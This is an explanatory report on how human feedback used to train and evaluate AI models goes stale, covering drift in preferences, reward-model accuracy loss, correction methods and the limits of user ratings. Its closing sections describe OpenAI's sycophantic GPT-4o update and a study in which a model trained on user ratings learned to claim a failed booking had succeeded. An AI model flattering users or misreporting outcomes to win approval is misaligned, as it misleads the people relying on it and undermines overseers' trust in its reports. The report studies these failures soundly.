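*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about 52 everyday preferences, including attitudes to risk and planning. Participants also named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. After 17.5% of the planned events that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This is a lot of change for two weeks, although the figure isn't adjusted for ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. The survey also measured personal preferences, which can change in different directions for many people while public norms stay the same.

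Companies' own standards have changed as well. Nie and colleagues report that Meta adjusted its instructions to labellers after one version of its characters overused emojis. The labellers' earlier judgments then reflected a standard that Meta no longer wanted. This change in one company's rules doesn't show what the public thinks.

Now that many more people use AI, the public may well expect it to behave differently than in 2023. This remains a conjecture until someone shows the same answers to comparable samples of people in different years and asks them the same question. The benefits agency could do this cheaply by keeping 50 answers that raise questions about the assistant's conduct and asking a new random sample of claimants each year which ones are acceptable. If the results changed, officials would still have to decide whether to change the assistant's behavior to match.

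### Why a reward model suits the answers it learned from

Labellers usually compare answers from only one version of a language model. As training then changes the model, its answers become less like the ones the labellers judged. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why this makes the reward model less accurate.

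Suppose labellers compared answers from an early version of the benefits assistant. Its short answers often left out important conditions, so the labellers usually chose longer ones, and the reward model learned to score long answers highly. Training with that reward model then pushes the assistant to write at length about everything. Every answer now includes the conditions, but the extra length is padding that claimants dislike. The reward model still gives the longest answer the highest score because its training data contained no comparisons between a complete answer and a padded one.

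The general argument needs only a little notation. Let L_old be the reward model's average error on pairs of answers from the old model, and L_new its average error on pairs from the new one. Developers adjust the reward model's parameters to make L_old as small as possible, but they need L_new to be as small as possible. If θ_old and θ_new are the best parameters for the two tasks, then by definition

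L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new)

The two sides are generally equal only until the language model changes. Collecting more comparisons of the old model's answers would not close the gap, because that only brings the reward model closer to θ_old. A reward model that exactly reproduced human judgment would avoid the problem, but Ackermann and colleagues reasonably assume that none does.

The reward model's scores can therefore keep rising while people's opinion of the answers stagnates or falls. For example, on real users' conversations, the reward model scored answers from Meta's twelfth version above those from the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in a live trial, engagement among the people who used the characters fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% on the reward model's scores as a warning sign. Engagement would be a poor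 goal for a benefits assistant, whose users want to finish quickly, but its predicted approval could differ from its actual approval in the same way.

### How much accuracy is lost?

Nie and colleagues also tested how well successive reward models predicted labellers' choices in each batch of data from late 2024. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model's training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
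|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Up to 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Up to 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Up to 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On conversations that labellers only read, the September model lost 15 points of accuracy on the next batch and then stayed roughly level. Retraining on each new batch restored the accuracy. When labellers chatted with the characters instead, the September model was right 50.3% of the time in October, no better than guessing.

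The table does not separate the loss caused by new answers from the effects of other changes, because Meta was also drawing on new conversations and revising some of the questions it asked labellers. A reversal in the labellers' tastes seems a less likely cause. If they had started judging similar answers the opposite way, the old and new data would have conflicted, but the December model, which learned from all four batches, still predicted September's choices well.

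Singh, Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of new models better by keeping the questions the same. They trained AI judges on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2, then tested them on pairs from newer, stronger models such as Gemma 3. On maths questions new to the judges, their accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower for the newer models' answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, it was 0.1 to 1.8 points lower.

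Old training data doesn't explain all of this drop. The same judges without any special training also did worse on the newer maths answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so those answers were probably harder to judge. The benefit of retraining is a better measure of staleness because it compares two judges on the same answers. Judges trained on newer models' maths answers beat those trained on older ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Their accuracy on the older models' answers ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better, so updating a judge did fairly little harm to its accuracy on older answers.

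This experiment measured whether judges could spot a correct answer, not whether they could predict what people like, so it is relevant to a benefits agency that buys its language model and never trains a reward model. If the agency uses an AI judge to check accuracy, it should test the judge again whenever it switches models.

Recent feedback can also be a poor match for the model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that training can go significantly worse when the reward model and the language model come from different lineages, even if the reward model scores highly on a benchmark. A developer that switches to another company's model might therefore need to rebuild its reward model on the new base as well as collect new judgments.

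A high score on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that a reward model is still fit for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared AI judges of various sizes on creative writing. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the fixed test but often produced worse results when used to guide live training.

### Collecting feedback in rounds

Developers have dealt with this problem by collecting feedback on each new version. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their models with fresh feedback roughly once a week. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit them with the first use of this approach. Meta followed in 2023, collecting data for Llama 2 in fourteen stages.

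More recently, Meta released eight public versions of its characters between August 2024 and April 2025. To test the value of recent prompts, it trained the same starting model on conversations from either the latest version or earlier ones. In a live trial, training on the latest conversations raised depth of engagement by 10.6% more than training on earlier ones. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that the reward system should also keep changing during training. Its method compares the current and proposed reward systems on the same answers, and keeps the current one when the evidence of a fault is unclear.

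Each extra round of feedback tends to improve the model less. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds, each with judgments of how the latest version of a small model answered 1,000 instructions. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and the model still exploited some of the reward model's errors after the fourth. Training on all the rounds together worked much better than using only the latest one, so old feedback is worth keeping even when new feedback is needed.

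This simulation used a large reward model with fixed preferences in place of people, so feedback from early rounds may be less useful in practice. Meta's data supports pooling old and new feedback, at least over three months, because its reward models got no worse on old batches as new batches were added.

### When an assistant remembers old preferences

An assistant that records past conversations also keeps old feedback about each user. Li and colleagues tested whether models detect when such a record is out of date. They wrote 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. One user likes philosophical discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. The model must choose which of five replies suits her now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

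All 25 models in the main test did worse on preferences that had changed, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors had been evenly spread, and every model showed this tendency. Both effects are small. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of all the questions right. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations.

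Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, had the same difficulty on 200 questions about changed preferences. They scored 28.5% and 63.5% with the full record, and did no better when given only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models therefore struggled mainly to work out what a life event implied, not to find it in a long record.

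People can also find it hard to infer a changed preference. In a check of 60 questions, the majority of a three-person panel chose the intended new preference 87% of the time, so the "right" answer was debatable in some cases. The benefits assistant could avoid much of this guesswork by asking. If a claimant who once wanted every detail has since started a full-time job, it could ask whether she now prefers a summary.

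### What to collect after each change

The agency can't tell from a fall in approval alone what caused it, and each possible cause requires different data. The agency can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| What may have changed | How to check | What to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Ask new and long-standing users to judge the same answers | Judgments from new people |
| Tasks | Test the same model on old and new questions | New prompts, with answers for people to judge |
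| Norms | Put the same answers to a comparable sample every year | Current views of what is acceptable, to inform new labelling instructions |
| Model | Put the same questions to the old and new models | Judgments of the new model's answers |

Several changes may happen at once. For instance, a new benefit for laid-off workers would bring in new claimants with new questions, and fresh ratings from existing users would cover neither the new claimants nor their questions.

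Some changes are also easier to detect than others. The agency knows when it will switch models, so it can collect judgments of the new answers before claimants see them. It can at least roughly track changes in users and tasks through its logs. A change in norms may not show up in the release schedule or the logs, so the agency would have to ask people regularly to find out.

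## Can old feedback be corrected instead of replaced?

Old feedback can be partly corrected. A developer can give old comparisons less weight, adjust ratings for a change in people's standards, or learn only from the parts of an old correction that would still improve the current model. Each method repairs a different kind of stale feedback. All need some up-to-date evidence, though fewer than 200 new judgments may be enough to reveal a large change in ratings.

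### Giving old comparisons less weight

The standard Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one permanent score. Son and colleagues let the score depend on the time t at which someone makes the comparison:

P(A over B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A, t) − r(B, t))))

Suppose a short explanation of a benefit decision scores one point more than a long one in January and one point less in June. The probability that a claimant prefers the short one then falls from 73% to 27%.

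The developer wants the scores for the present, T, but has only comparisons from the past. The method, Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimisation (NS-DPO), treats every old comparison as evidence about the present but reduces the penalty for getting older ones wrong:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log P(chosen over rejected at time T)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest period have a weight of 1, those from one period earlier γ, those from two periods earlier γ², and so on. As γ approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary one, which weights all comparisons equally.

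NS-DPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It takes an answer's score from the language model itself:

r(A) = τ × log(probability that the trained model writes A / probability that the starting model writes A)

The full formula has another term, but it cancels out because it is the same for both answers. The constant τ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

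### Outdated data or too little data

If the benefits agency sets γ at 0.95 per week, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 weeks, because 0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5. After a year, it has 7% of its original weight.

Discounting also limits how much the agency can gain from a long archive. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give an equally precise estimate:

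effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For a long archive with 100 comparisons a week, the effective sample size is 100 × (1 + γ) / (1 − γ), or 3,900 when γ is 0.95. Ten years of data would contain 52,000 comparisons but give no more precision than 3,900 equally weighted ones.

A lower γ follows changes faster but leaves less data. The table assumes that the share of claimants who prefer the short explanation is near 50% and has long been falling by 0.1 percentage points a week.

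| γ | Weight halves after | Effective sample size | Margin of error (points) | Error from outdated data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 weeks | 1,900 | ±2.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 weeks | 3,900 | ±1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 69 weeks | 19,900 | ±0.7 | 9.9 |

With γ at 0.99, the estimate looks very precise but is almost 10 points out of date. If preferences had not changed, 0.99 would be the best choice of the three.

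Son and colleagues' theory also divides the error into a learning part and a tracking part. It sets γ from an upper limit on the total drift, which it assumes the developer knows. In practice, the agency would have to estimate that limit from recent comparisons. For a simplified type of model, the theory guarantees a maximum shortfall. If the limit on drift stays the same, halving that maximum takes 16 times as much data. Comparable guarantees for stable preferences need only four times as much.

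### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues created all the drift in their experiments themselves. In a small artificial problem, preferences changed gradually between periods 34 and 66, then stayed the same until period 100. Discounting beat ordinary DPO and stayed above 80% accuracy for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. The researchers also tried a sliding window, which drops data older than a fixed age. A window of 33 periods eventually did about as well as discounting, but longer windows included conflicting old data and did worse.

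They then trained a version of Llama 2 on survey questions about world affairs, gradually replacing American opinions with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that did not account for time. Adding the date to each question hardly helped.

In other tests, the labels switched partway through from one reward model's preferences to another's. NS-DPO's lead reached 20 points when most preferences flipped and the switch came late. When 70% or fewer flipped, ordinary DPO did about as well. Real changes may be much milder. On Chatbot Arena, the stronger model's share of decisive votes barely moved during 2024, so discounting old feedback might have helped little there.

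In one set of tests, the researchers also calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a real developer wouldn't know. NS-DPO did as well as DPO when there was no drift, so trying it seems fairly safe. But these experiments don't show how much it would improve a deployed assistant.

### Correcting ratings against unchanged models

Ratings of whether an answer is acceptable need a different correction, because people's standards can rise while their choices between answers stay the same. Chen and colleagues showed that the rise can be measured on some models and its effect removed from the ratings of other models.

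They tested this on 18 frozen models, meaning models whose versions had not changed, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they took these steps:

1. Set aside all votes on pairs that included the model.
2. Use the remaining votes on frozen pairs to estimate each month's effect, which is how much more often voters chose "both are bad" that month, comparing each pair only with itself.
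3. Subtract the month's effect from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
4. Measure the trend that remains.

Before the correction, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average trend was +1.40 percentage points a month. After the correction, the average trend was +0.19 points a month, with a significant rise for three models and a significant fall for one. Because the correction for each model came entirely from votes on other models, this reduction is good evidence that most of the drift was common to all of them.

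The benefits agency could do something similar by keeping last year's assistant as a reference. Suppose claimants reject 15% of the old version's answers in January and 23% in July, while their rejections of the current version rise from 12% to 17%. Since the old version hasn't changed, its 8-point rise is due to stricter standards. By January's standards, claimants would have rejected only 9% of the current version's July answers, so it has improved by 3 points even though its rejection rate rose by 5.

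The July correction requires votes cast in July on the old version. Extending an earlier trend instead would be risky because the pace can change. On Chatbot Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pairs rose 6.5 percentage points in the first seven months. At that pace, it would have risen about 14 points after 15 months, but it rose 17.8.

Subtracting the same number of points from every model is also only approximate. The rejection rate rose by 2.12 points a month for pairs of open-weight models, whose answers voters rejected fairly often. It rose by 0.97 points a month for commercial models with stable answer lengths, whose answers voters rejected less than half as often. If claimants rejected only 5% of the current assistant's answers, subtracting 8 points would give a negative rate. The agency should therefore choose a reference of similar quality to the current assistant.

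A frozen model still receives new questions, which may be harder than the old ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that saved questions and answers would be a stricter reference. Saved answers would also remain available if the developer withdrew the model. The agency would have to leave out any answer that a new benefit rule had made wrong, since claimants would have good reason to reject it.

### Learning from corrections of an older model

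When a new model replaces an old one, people's corrections of the old one's output may be worse than what the new model already writes. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in machine translation at Amazon. Human editors had corrected translations by older systems, and the company wanted to use their edits to improve a newer model.

Editors usually fix what is wrong and leave the rest. Of about 24,000 edited Hindi segments, 55% were closer in wording to the old system's translation, and 24% were closer to the new model's. The edited segments therefore kept much of the old system's style along with the editors' improvements.

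Dhaipule and colleagues define preference data as stale for a particular model if a non-negligible share of the examples meets two conditions. Q_k is quality on dimension k, such as accuracy, fluency or style:

- Q_k(old edit) > Q_k(model's own answer) on a few dimensions
- Q_k(old edit) < Q_k(model's own answer) on all the others

An adviser's correction to the benefits assistant from last year might use plainer words than the new model's answer but leave out an exception that the new answer includes. If the agency trained the assistant to copy the correction, the assistant could learn both the plain wording and the omission.

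Ordinary DPO doesn't prevent this. It widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, but it can do so by making both more likely, as long as the preferred one gains more. StalePO instead uses this loss:

loss = s(r(edit)) − s(r(edit) − r(old output)) + λ × max(0, log(p₀(own answer) / p(own answer)))

Here s is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The first term lowers the probability of the edit, and the second lowers that of the old output even more, so the model can learn what the editor improved without copying the edit. The last term is an anchor that adds a penalty only if the probability of the model's original answer is lower now (p) than before training (p₀). The score r also includes a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved at each word, to keep changes local.

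The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model and had an AI judge apply seven quality checks to its translations. The table gives the change in the share of Hindi segments that passed all seven.

| Training method | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Copying the old edits | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| DPO with the word-level measure | +0.5 |
| DPO with the anchor | −0.2 |
| Downward push alone | +0.6 |
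| Downward push and anchor | +7.4 |
| StalePO, with all three | +14.9 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points. For Turkish, the AI judge scored the gain at 4.6 points, but no human checked this result. Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary, but two of them achieved half the gain without the third, the word-level measure.

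The improvement came with a drop in accuracy. The share of Hindi segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the AI judge and by 3.5 according to the translators, partly because the model left some phrases untranslated. The company doesn't publish the actual pass rates, so it is hard to tell how serious the drop is. In a benefits assistant, a similar drop could outweigh a large improvement in style.

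The old edits were also a poor test of the new model. Copying them raised BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, by 8.4 points, but overall quality hardly improved. StalePO had the lowest BLEU score of all the methods, so a developer that used the old edits as the correct answers would have chosen the wrong method.

StalePO works only when the old edits are still better than the new model's output in some respects. If they are better in every respect, the developer should train the model to copy them instead. Someone therefore has to find out where the new model is weak. For Hindi, the researchers did this before training and kept only edits that improved style or punctuation. They did not filter the Turkish edits, which may partly explain the smaller gain for Turkish.

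### Updating while people use the system

A system that gets feedback on each answer can adjust as it goes along. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, did this for summaries of product reviews. Their system keeps a profile of how much each user cares about topics such as price or durability. After each summary, the user gives a score between 0 and 1, and the system updates the profile:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(η × (score − usual score) × topic's share of the summary)

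Suppose a user's profile gives price and durability a weight of 0.5 each. The user then gives a summary that is 80% about price a score 0.2 above their usual score. With a learning rate η of 1, the weight on price rises to 0.53 and the weight on durability falls to 0.47. One rating therefore changes the weights only slightly, which limits the damage from a careless answer but slows the response to a real change in the user's preferences.

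In a simulation where a user's interest moved from one topic to another, the system's profile of the user took time to catch up. It adapted better when the system sometimes chose review sentences at random instead of always choosing the best fit for the current profile. A benefits assistant that always gave short explanations, for example, would never learn that a claimant had started to prefer long ones. The agency could occasionally vary the length, but it should not experiment with whether to mention an exception.

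Roy and colleagues also prove a limit on the system's total error that grows with the amount of drift. When the feedback came from three more independent evaluators, two of which did not share the system's way of representing topics, updating raised average scores by only 0.002 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. All of this feedback was simulated. People preferred the personalised summaries to generic ones in 70% of comparisons, but that study did not test whether the system could follow a change in their preferences.

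Discounting by age also forgets everything at the same rate, even though a claimant who starts to prefer longer explanations still wants them to be accurate. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) developed a method that responds to a surprisingly bad prediction by increasing uncertainty only about the features of the answer involved. They tested it on real ratings from 1,500 people, with artificial changes in some users' preferences. It beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. A model that received no updates did worse than choosing answers at random.

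This method needs a rating for each answer it selects. It also treated about 40% of interactions as surprising, so it probably reacts to noise as well as to real changes. Reacting to noise may matter less in a simulation than with claimants who contradict themselves within a few days.

### What each method can repair

| What has changed | Possible correction | Up-to-date evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
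| People's choices between answers | Discounting | Recent comparisons, with dates |
| People's standards for an acceptable answer | Recalibration against unchanged models or answers | New ratings of the unchanged reference |
| The model | Selective reuse, as in StalePO | Where the new model is still weak |
| One user's preferences | Continuous updating, as in PREFER | That user's ratings of current answers |

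If the mix of users has changed but each group's views have not, the agency can reweight old judgments by group, provided it recorded who gave them. For questions about an entirely new benefit, it may have no relevant feedback to correct.

### Why corrections cannot replace new judgments

Suppose the agency stopped collecting feedback in May, when 65% of claimants preferred the short explanation. In June, claimants ask the same kinds of questions as before. The share who prefer the short explanation might still be 65%, or it might have fallen to 40%. The agency's records would be identical in both cases, so no algorithm could use them to determine which is true.

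Discounting doesn't solve this problem. If ten weeks pass without new comparisons, every weight in the archive shrinks by the same factor, γ^10. The old comparisons keep the same relative importance, so training produces the same model as before.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that a monitor that tracks only a system's inputs cannot detect a change in the correct outputs if the inputs stay the same. In its tests, such a change affected none of the indirect measures. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Monitoring without labels can still detect changes that affect the inputs, such as a wave of questions about redundancy.

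An AI judge could rate the June answers, but its ratings would be wrong if claimants' preferences had changed and the judge's had not. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many AI ratings with a few human ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

rejection rate = AI judge's rate on many answers + (people's rate − AI judge's rate on a smaller sample)

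Suppose the AI judge rejects 8% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200, claimants reject 20% and the judge rejects 9%. The estimated share of answers that claimants would reject is then 8% + (20% − 9%) = 19%. A poor AI judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the human ratings correct the judge's errors.

### How small can the fresh sample be?

The answer depends mainly on how large a change the agency needs to detect. In Chen and colleagues' 14 long-running pairs, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3% over an average of 5.3 months. If the agency already knew the earlier rate precisely, about 190 new judgments would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it had to measure both rates, it would need about 400 judgments for each.

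Smaller changes require far more data. The next table starts from a known rejection rate of 17.1% and assumes that it rises by 1.71 points a month, as it did on Chatbot Arena.

| Time since the last measurement | Rise (points) | New judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 | About 3,900 |
| 3 months | 5.1 | About 450 |
| 6 months | 10.3 | About 120 |

For drift at this speed, a sample of 450 every three months would be much more economical than a monthly check. The agency would still need to check immediately after a new model or benefit rule, since either could cause a sudden change.

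These figures assume a random sample of claimants who each judge one answer. If the agency asked 19 people for ten judgments each, the 190 judgments would contain less information, because one person's judgments tend to be similar. A sample of 190 would also include only about 19 people from a group that makes up a tenth of claimants, too few to detect most changes in that group's views.

AI ratings could reduce the number of human judgments the agency needs. If the AI judge's verdicts correlated at 0.7 with claimants' verdicts, and the agency combined the two in the best proportion, it would need about half as many human judgments for the same precision.

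Frequent checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If the agency ran a separate test every week with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year even if nothing changed. Zhang and colleagues use wider margins that keep the total risk below a chosen limit however long monitoring continues. However, their test follows the average error since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a late change. After 40 normal weeks, ten weeks with an error rate 10 points higher would raise the average by only 2 points.

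A sample large enough to detect a change may still be too small to correct for it. With 190 judgments and a rejection rate of 23%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. The agency could monitor for changes with small samples and collect a larger set of judgments when one suggests that the old feedback no longer holds.

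## How far can feedback from live use be trusted?

Feedback from live use is better at revealing faults than at showing that a system works well. Most users never give any, and those who do may approve of an answer that later harms them. Feedback becomes even less reliable when a developer trains the system on it, because the system can then learn to win approval without giving better answers.

The reliability of user feedback matters when an AI system must meet conditions to stay in use. Ratings and complaints are the cheapest evidence for an operator to collect, but they are also the easiest figures to improve without changing the system.

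### What can be collected after release

The benefits agency could collect seven kinds of feedback. The delays are rough estimates.

| Feedback | What it measures | Who is missing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | First reaction to an answer | The large majority who don't click | Seconds |
| Complaints | Problems that someone noticed and bothered to report | People who didn't notice, or didn't know how to complain | Days to weeks |
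| Corrections and retries | Signs in the conversation that an answer fell short | People who believed a wrong answer, or gave up | Minutes |
| Sampled conversations | Quality as a reviewer sees it | People who stopped using the assistant or refused access | Days to weeks |
| Incident reports | Serious, visible harm | People with small losses, or losses nobody traced to the assistant | Days to months |
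| Field studies | What people do with the answers | People who don't volunteer | Months |
| Outcomes | Whether claimants got what they were entitled to | People who never applied | Weeks to years |

Very few people rate answers. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1–3% of users do, and that those users often hold extreme opinions. The figure seems to come from a company's blog post, but the rate was similar for New York's MyCity chatbot, where users rated the answers to about 3% of questions.

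Suppose 10,000 claimants use the benefits assistant and 80% are satisfied. Satisfied claimants leave a rating 1% of the time, and dissatisfied ones 4% of the time. The agency receives 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, so its approval rate is 50%. If a new screen design then doubles the rate at which satisfied claimants click, approval rises to 67%, although the answers are the same. In general,

approval among raters = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

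where s is the share of claimants who are satisfied, and a and b are the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied claimants leave a rating. The agency can count its thumbs up and thumbs down, but those two numbers are not enough to work out three unknowns.

Complaints have a different gap, because a claimant who wrongly believes she doesn't qualify has no reason to complain. Rao and colleagues, in their report for NIST, cite research suggesting that people also stay silent if reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can report. One expert they consulted expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

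Corrections and retries are more common, because people make them to get a better answer. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found this kind of feedback in about 30% of conversations. But it can be hard to interpret. A claimant who rephrases her question may have disliked the answer or remembered something she left out.

A reviewer who reads a random sample of conversations can find mistakes that claimants missed, but usually can't tell what the claimants did next. Incident reports cover some of the consequences, mostly the dramatic ones. Another expert told NIST that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. An error that cost thousands of claimants a small sum each might never lead to a report.

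Field studies can show whether claimants understand an answer and act on it. They are slow to arrange, and even research exempt from full ethics review can take months to get approval, according to the same NIST report. Outcomes are closest to what the agency cares about, but they have many causes besides the assistant and can arrive too late. If an appeal takes nine months and the agency has changed the language model in the meantime, the result is evidence about the earlier system.

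### Training on dissatisfaction

Complaints made during a conversation can still be useful for training. Wang and colleagues worked with 88,920 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 12% of them and satisfaction in 5%, which leaves 83% with no clear signal either way. Most training methods need examples of good answers, so the researchers designed one, called DRIFT, that relies mainly on the bad ones:

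1. Train the model briefly on 491 conversations in which a user rejected one answer and accepted the next.
2. Take each answer that a user disliked and treat it as the rejected half of a pair.
3. Have the current model write a new answer after reading the user's complaint and an instruction to improve, and treat this as the preferred half.
4. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, then repeat from step 2 with the updated model.

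They tested the method on the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5. The last column gives the best score from up to two rounds of training, with about 4,000 or 11,000 complaints.

| Test | Model | Original | After step 1 | Best with DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench score | 7B | 48.7 | 49.1 | 51.7 |
| WildBench score | 14B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 7B | 37.7% | 42.7% | 46.6% |
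| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 14B | 36.7% | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 7B | 39.7% | 42.1% | 42.7% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 14B | 43.6% | 45.8% | 47.5% |

The gains on WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users, are modest but fairly consistent. AI judges tend to favour long answers, and the win rates are less impressive once adjusted for length. After that adjustment, the complaints added only 0.7 and 1.7 percentage points to the gains from the 491 accepted corrections.

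A rival method, SPIN, which used answers that had satisfied users as fixed examples to copy, did much worse. The smaller model's WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 37.9 in two rounds. Wang and colleagues think the satisfying answers had probably become stale. Copying an old good answer can hold a model back, but a bad answer may stay useful for longer because a better model should still avoid it.

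DRIFT can train an assistant to avoid correct answers, which would matter a great deal to the benefits agency. If the assistant correctly tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify and she objects, the method treats that answer as the one to avoid. Nobody checks that the replacement answer is better. GPT-4 decided which users were dissatisfied, using rules it had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings, so any bias in those ratings could affect its decisions. Wang and colleagues found no increase in toxic answers or in compliance with harmful requests, but neither test would detect an assistant that had learned to give in when people complained.

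### What practitioners told NIST

An operator who wants better evidence will run into practical obstacles. Rao and colleagues collected them in three workshops in April and May 2025, which had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and in a review of 87 papers. Their six categories cover functionality, large-scale impacts, operations, human factors, security and compliance. Human factors, which include user feedback, made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the researchers suggest that this area may be relatively underexplored.

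One of the main obstacles is that the companies involved each lack information the others have. A model's developer may not know how people use it unless the deployer tracks this and reports it. The deployer can't see the training data or the model's inner workings. If the benefits agency had bought its assistant from a provider, the agency would receive the complaints, but the provider would have the information needed to explain them.

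Attendees said that companies won't build monitoring tools unless customers want to pay for them, and that companies have little reason to report incidents. Monitoring also costs money for computing, reviewers and trained staff. Vendors release new features so quickly that deployers struggle to work out how to monitor each one before it goes live.

Attendees did not agree on how often to monitor. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether the schedule should depend on the calendar, events or both.

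The report lists problems but does not estimate how common or serious each one is. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary for the public, the first gap listed is a lack of research on feedback loops between people and AI. Attendees asked how to use the latest customer feedback in training and how to tell when a model has become stale. The report records these questions but does not propose a sample size, a maximum age for feedback or a correction for people who don't respond.

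One attendee asked how monitoring for drift changes when developers act on the results more quickly. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows what can go wrong.

### How user ratings helped to spoil GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the relative weight of these signals shapes the models' behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

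An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the users' signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the users' signal has a weight of 10%, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If that weight rises to 40% and the scores on each signal stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the user trial, which measured side-by-side preferences and patterns of use as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Expert testers sensed a problem, but some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

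OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the next two days. By Sunday the fault was clear. Late that night the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

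Live feedback had therefore contributed to the fault and then helped to expose it. OpenAI doesn't explain why users' reactions were favourable in the trial and unfavourable after the release. Perhaps the trial mostly added up quick reactions to single answers, whereas after the release people could describe what bothered them and compare their experiences. The large number of users probably helped as well, but relying on scale to reveal a fault also exposes more people to it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a fault that took three days to recognise could reach many of them.

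OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when trials with users looked good.

### Learning to please the people who rate

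Researchers had already shown in simulations that training on user ratings could produce worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

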